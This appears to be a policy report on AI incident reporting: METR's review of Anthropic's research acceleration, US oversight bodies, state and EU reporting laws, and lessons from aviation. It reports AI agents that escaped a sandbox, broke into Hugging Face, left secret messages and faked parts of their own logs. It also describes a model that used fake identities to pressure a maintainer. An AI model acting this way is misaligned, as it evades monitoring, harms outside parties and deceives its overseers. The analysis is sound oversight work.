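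METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power. The gains might still be smaller on messy work that is hard to define or grade, which the tests barely cover.

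#### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

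An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the outcome depends on who makes the judgment. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

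METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at double its earlier speed, it would have made more than seven months' worth of its earlier progress in that time. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

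#### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most alarming finding, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. METR disclosed where redactions mattered to its conclusions and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

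Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason, saying that the details were also commercially sensitive. The argument has some force, because a warning that helps competitors speed up would add to the danger. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Showing the full evidence to officials bound by secrecy would address most of both sides' concerns. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence.

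METR's access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

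Even so, outside reviewers found problems that readers of Anthropic's reports could easily have missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case relied on a staff survey that METR considered very weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also worked with Redwood Research on a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, which found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's own agents until 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since announced fixes for the vulnerabilities affecting live systems, but that METR has not verified them. A monitor's real detection rate may therefore be well below the 90% in the calculation above.

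### Models that nobody monitors

An evaluator can visit Anthropic because Anthropic runs its own models. But an open-weight model may be running on someone's private computer, where its developer doesn't see the requests or the results. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy AI.

They consider one demonstration more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a self-spreading program, that changed its strategy as it moved between devices. Such a worm would leave no trace in any AI company's logs, so the first signal would probably come from a victim or a security firm. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which could help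 with large systems but would do little against models small enough to run on ordinary machines.

Matias and Zhang also object to laws that base the monitoring of models on the computing power used to train them. A modest model with access to a company's payment system could do more immediate damage than a far stronger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by how autonomously an agent acts, where an organisation deploys it and what tools it has. The UK study shows that researchers can collect some of this information without help from developers. But these criteria would be harder to apply than a measure of computing power, which regulators can calculate once for each model, because they would have to reassess an agent whenever its owner gave it a new tool.

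Capability tests can partly make up for the lack of monitoring. Anyone can test an open-weight model once it is released, but by then it can't be recalled. Testing the most advanced closed models gives earlier warning, because open-weight models lag them by months. A dangerous result gives defenders some time to prepare before others can download a similar model, but only if the testers tell them about it.

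### CAISSI and the White House

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, but the administration has not published the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a model has to pass, or whether CAISI found no problems with a model when it publishes nothing about it.

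The centre is small for its task, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since.

The dispute over CAISSI's independence began in October, when the news site The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.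 Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals.

Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters think it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but in a statement it cited the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that President Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

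The official's reason has merit. A warning is useless if it never reaches anyone who can act on it, and a tester working far from senior decision-makers in the Commerce Department may struggle to be heard. But the same officials who promote American leadership in AI would then supervise the people whose findings might slow it down. What the critics describe could happen, but the reporting does not establish why CAISI stopped publishing. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage the centre, so White House involvement may have begun well before Congress asked its questions.

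Britain's experience with AISI suggests that an institute can be part of the government and still be candid. AISI publishes results that embarrass companies and sometimes itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes how AISI disclosed that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during one of its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. Bot Mutiny reports that, in an AISI test, the model created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It failed to contain its own test, but because it published what happened, other testers can check theirs for the same weakness.

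The Trump administration relies heavily on companies to warn of dangers themselves. In September the president asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

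## Laws that require companies to report incidents

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these laws. Californian officials concluded that it fell below their reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covered it. The United States has no federal law aimed at such incidents.

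### The parts of a reporting duty

An incident-reporting law has to specify who must report, what they must report, how soon, to whom, who else may read the report, and the penalty for not reporting. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because a company that decides an event falls outside it won't consider the other requirements.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish its investigation first. A deadline that ran from the end of the investigation would allow that delay, but one that ran from the first good evidence would not.

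A company will probably write a more candid incident report if competitors and opponents in court can't read it. But other developers and possible victims then learn nothing from the report unless the authority passes on a warning.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Originally due in August 2026 |
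| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What counts | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| How soon | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
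| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
| Who may read it | Officials; exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Authorities, under a duty of confidentiality | Same |
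| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same as Article 55 |

### The state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template. Each applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

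The three acts differ most in their reporting deadlines. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian act, which gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. Under *Section 1422* (2026), published by the New York State Senate, the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, counted from reasonable belief. The newer reasonable-belief wording makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. All three acts let a company amend its report when it learns more.

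California's version of the 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and most kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been hurt already. This is narrower than Fischer and Presta's description, which includes any accident that poses such a risk. If a model were attacking a hospital's computers and had not yet injured a patient, the developer might have no duty under these acts to warn anyone.

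Penalties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these acts if they don't. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets out New York's penalties, which only the attorney general can pursue. The fines are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

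The public will see very little of what companies report. California must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York must do the same from 2028, and Illinois by 2029. All three states will anonymise and combine the details. So few companies train models of this size that an informative summary could easily identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to keep the summaries vague.

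The state laws also give the authorities other sources of information. Members of the public can file reports. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal a weakness before it causes an incident. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

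New York opened an online portal on 10 November for large developers to register by the new year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The two duties in the EU AI Act

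Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

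The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code is voluntary, and companies that have not signed it are bound only by the Act's vaguer wording.

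Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a power grid. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the system's provider must report incidents, and that this duty is meant to give authorities early warning. The provider must report to the national authority that supervises such products once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of either duty carry the same maximum fine, which the law firm Latham & Watkins gives as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

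Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027. A postponement would leave Article 73 with little to apply to in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face breach under state law

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, which New York sets out in *Section 1420* (2026), published by the New York State Senate. An event qualifies if it meets any one of four descriptions.

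- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it fails this test whatever the agents copied.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the known damage was nowhere near that scale.
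- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause is open to much argument. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's investigation as reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks like deception aimed at the developer.

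The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception appears only in the clause on deception, and covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking by having a model attack a practice target, which is not obviously a test designed to elicit falsification of the developer's logs.

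The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. A group that large that hides its actions and breaks into another company could plausibly do far worse with a different goal. But these agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and they did limited damage. Reasonable people could disagree, and the developer decides first, though it has an obvious interest in concluding that it doesn't have to report.

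California officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but an odd answer in this case, because the attackers were OpenAI's own models.

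The governor's office defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The act requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' acts, but their first reports are due in 2028 and 2029. Until a legislature acts, all three states will use a definition that no AI breakout has clearly met, as Fischer and Presta note.

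#### The wider definition New York dropped

New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. Its definition of a "safety incident", reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions. The company would still have had to decide whether the breach gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the definition did not require anyone to have been injured. An amending act, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced this text.

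In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the breach its leaders have called for strengthening SB 53.

### The same breach under EU law

The EU's definition of a serious incident sets a lower threshold for harm, but still requires harm. Under Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the listed results.

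| Result required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not: the company recovered, and a platform for sharing models is unlikely to count |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents obtained personal data unlawfully |
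| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable: the agents took private code and credentials, but "serious" has no clear meaning |

DLA Piper notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, and that industry has criticised the confusion. Whether the breach qualifies may also depend on what counts as property. If stolen code and the cost of replacing compromised credentials count, it could qualify without any physical damage.

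Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI's breach arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Commission guidance favours a broad reading, since it treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the voluntary code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. But the guidance does not bind the courts, which will ultimately decide what the Act means.

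OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway, which was a better result than in California, but the legal question remains open. A company that wants good relations with a regulator may report an event even when it could have withheld it, but a less cooperative company could use the same wording to justify not reporting.

### The federal position in the United States

American companies have some federal duties that can apply to AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Federal laws require some health and financial companies to report leaks of personal information, and all 50 states have their own data-breach laws. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads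 consumers about the safety of its products.

These rules are binding, but Congress and regulators wrote them to protect investors, consumers and personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to report it if none of these is affected. Criminal law does not easily fill this gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal law against hacking is hard to apply when an AI system acted by itself, because it requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

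The administration has so far relied on promises and warnings. In September, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to four layers of controls and audits. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that a court could not enforce it.

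In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, as Hoefer reports, and its leaders warned that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, so the demand has political weight but is not backed by regulation. The incident guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the next day is also voluntary.

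According to Stan, Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice chair of the task force, will build a more permanent process for AI companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force adopted its charter at the October meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. It is still undecided whether Michael's process will be compulsory.

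State law could give the new process legal force even if Congress does nothing. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 each let the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates the state act if it fails to meet that standard. This could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, though only against companies that chose to follow it.

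The arrangement could also leave states with less information. California does not require the federal standard to include reports to the state, whereas New York requires that it receive a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits comparable to those Illinois will require of large developers from 2028.

### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

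The Commission has gone further than any US authority in using its formal powers to respond to the 2026 breaches. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October, without naming the companies, that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

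On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. Stanciuc writes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

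The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption fits the research prototype well, since OpenAI did not intend to release it, but would fit GPT-5.6 Sol less well if customers could already use that model.

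The Act makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which it still covers. It uses this phrase for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one, so the exception may not apply to them, even though they attacked a real company. The Act may therefore not cover a company whose models escape by accident, although it covers one that plans a test in the outside world.

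People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The offence would then be failing to properly assess and reduce the models' risks, whether or not the companies had to report the incidents. This is probably the Commission's stronger case because it avoids the dispute over what a serious incident is, but it would leave that dispute unresolved for the next company that has to decide whether to report. The Commission may also have difficulty applying it to the Hugging Face breach, at least, which took place in July, before its enforcement powers began.

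### How wide the definition should be

A narrow definition of an incident has advantages. Companies and regulators can usually agree on whether an event caused death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. An agency can read a few reports carefully but may miss an important one among thousands. Reports also describe security weaknesses, so each additional copy in a government office gives attackers another opportunity to steal that information.

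Few developers are above the computing threshold, so a state office is unlikely to be overwhelmed with reports. The known breaches of 2026 involved roughly a dozen outside organisations. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the office would receive only two or three reports a week. Companies would already have checked that a breach took place, so there should be fewer false alarms than automatic monitoring can produce. The number of reports could grow quickly if the duty covered everything customers' agents do, which is a reason to begin with developers' own training, tests and internal use. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends including incidents in these three areas, and near misses.

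A wider definition might have led to an earlier report in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day. Even if the breach had counted under the present wording, California's deadline would have been 4 August and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, both after the public announcement. But OpenAI's staff had found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. If OpenAI had been required to report that within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

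A reporting requirement would probably have helped more inside the company than at the state office, which was unlikely to have been able to prevent the attack in three days. Somebody with the authority to sign a report would have had to read about the compromised server and decide what it meant, which did not happen under OpenAI's own procedures.

Adopting the US agencies' broader definition of a control incident would create a different problem, because the agencies have not yet decided how significant an action must be to qualify. One developer might report every agent that opened a forbidden file while another reported only break-ins, and the first would look more dangerous because it reported more openly. A better trigger for reporting would be an event that needs little interpretation, such as an agent entering a third party's computer system without permission or taking administrator-level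 control of its developer's system. This trigger would not cover the false homicide tip or the visa applications, but it would have required reports of the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches without anyone having to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

A wider definition would still not have guaranteed Services Australia an earlier warning. Under all three state laws, the report goes to state officials, who may but need not pass it to other authorities. None of the reporting provisions requires a developer to tell the organisation its models broke into.

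## Investigating incidents and learning from near misses

After an incident is reported, somebody still has to find out why it happened, decide what should change and make sure those changes are made. In the case of the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model, investigators would first preserve the evidence: the agent's logs, the exact version of the model and the settings of the test. They would then reconstruct how the model got from the practice form to the real one, and look for causes. The broken practice page triggered the incident, but the model could reach the State Department only because the test gave it access to the live web.

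The investigators might recommend blocking government websites during such tests and ending a run when the practice page fails. To check these changes, a tester would break the page on purpose and watch what the model does. Anthropic would then share the lesson with other developers, who may well use practice websites too.

US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that, according to Hoefer, asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyse root causes, write after-action reports and strengthen controls before a system resumes work. Developers do all of this themselves. They know their own systems best, but they also have reasons to stop at a convenient cause, such as a web page that failed to load, rather than a decision to run tests without enough monitoring.

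Developers also have few established ways to share what they learn. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls for timely warnings to the people who can act on them. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 it was unclear how they used the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

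### How aviation investigates accidents

Aviation has decades of practice at investigating incidents, and in the United States the investigator is separate from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, licenses pilots and certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and cannot make rules or impose fines. In 1975, Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. An investigator sometimes has to criticise the regulator, as the NTSB did after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

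The board can demand evidence by subpoena. It also borrows specialists from the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, who help gather facts but do not write the analysis. It excludes representatives of claimants and insurers. It then publishes the facts, a probable cause and recommendations. Victims can use the facts in court, but federal law bars them from using the board's report, including its finding of cause, in a lawsuit for damages.

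Because the NTSB cannot order changes, it publicly tracks what happens to its recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each one it receives. Adoption can still be slow. In 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the approach before investigators could retrieve the audio. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. Congress required them in 2024, a few months after the Alaska Airlines investigators lost a recording in the same way.

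### Confidential reports of near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a near miss that only one airline heard about. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

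The FAA set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

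The immunity it offers is narrow. The FAA does not use a report against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension when four conditions hold:

- The pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
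- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it would not stop an injured passenger from suing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Airline pilots file reports partly to protect their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their employers worry more about lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment, so waiving individual penalties would do little to encourage reporting in AI. Engineers might still have used a confidential channel to warn about the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a description of a large AI experiment might fit only two or three companies.

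AI incidents also leave different evidence from aircraft accidents. An AI agent may be able to alter its own logs, which an aircraft cannot do with its flight recorder. Investigators can examine a broken bolt, but nobody can yet identify the part of a model that caused it to break into another company's systems. However, investigators can rerun a model many times under the same conditions without endangering passengers, as long as the developer keeps the model and lets them use it.

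NTSB investigations commonly take one to two years. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times, so AI investigators would need to publish early findings and correct them later. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take place, but no public body has a comparable count of what AI agents do.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach led to the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI, although only a single two-day visit at the end of July was planned. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out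 gaps, and they revised their findings substantially each time. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 logs of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the logs were complete, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

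The inquiry changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI described agents looking for the answers to their test. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, and that many of them had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible to complete. This suggests that checking beforehand that each exercise had a solution might have removed much of the reason to cheat. Hiding the answers better would not have helped an agent with an impossible exercise.

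METR also could not question the research prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the reruns that make AI incidents easier to investigate than plane crashes. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data. It estimated that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the logs. It found no sign of larger tampering but could not rule it out.

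There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the team. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of deliberate deception, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential logs to a competitor.

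Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have contributed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public therefore has only the company's account of what may be the most important cause. The logs were limited too. The official period began on 26 June, earlier than Fortune reported, but nearly all the logs dated from 7 July or later.

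| | NTSB investigation | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The NTSB, under federal law | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI chose the dates; both agreed the questions |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoena | None |
| Time to final report | Commonly one to two years | Four weeks |
| Who can withhold information from the public | The NTSB, within laws on trade secrets and recordings | OpenAI, for anything not already public |
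| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks its recommendations | Remedies were outside the scope |

METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with legal powers would not have to consider whether the next company will grant access.

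METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports from companies are not enough and wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

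GovAI published its proposals on 18 September, three weeks after METR's report. They would cover the whole sequence from report to repair:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which Hugging Face could not do.
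5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the rest of the industry hears the lesson.

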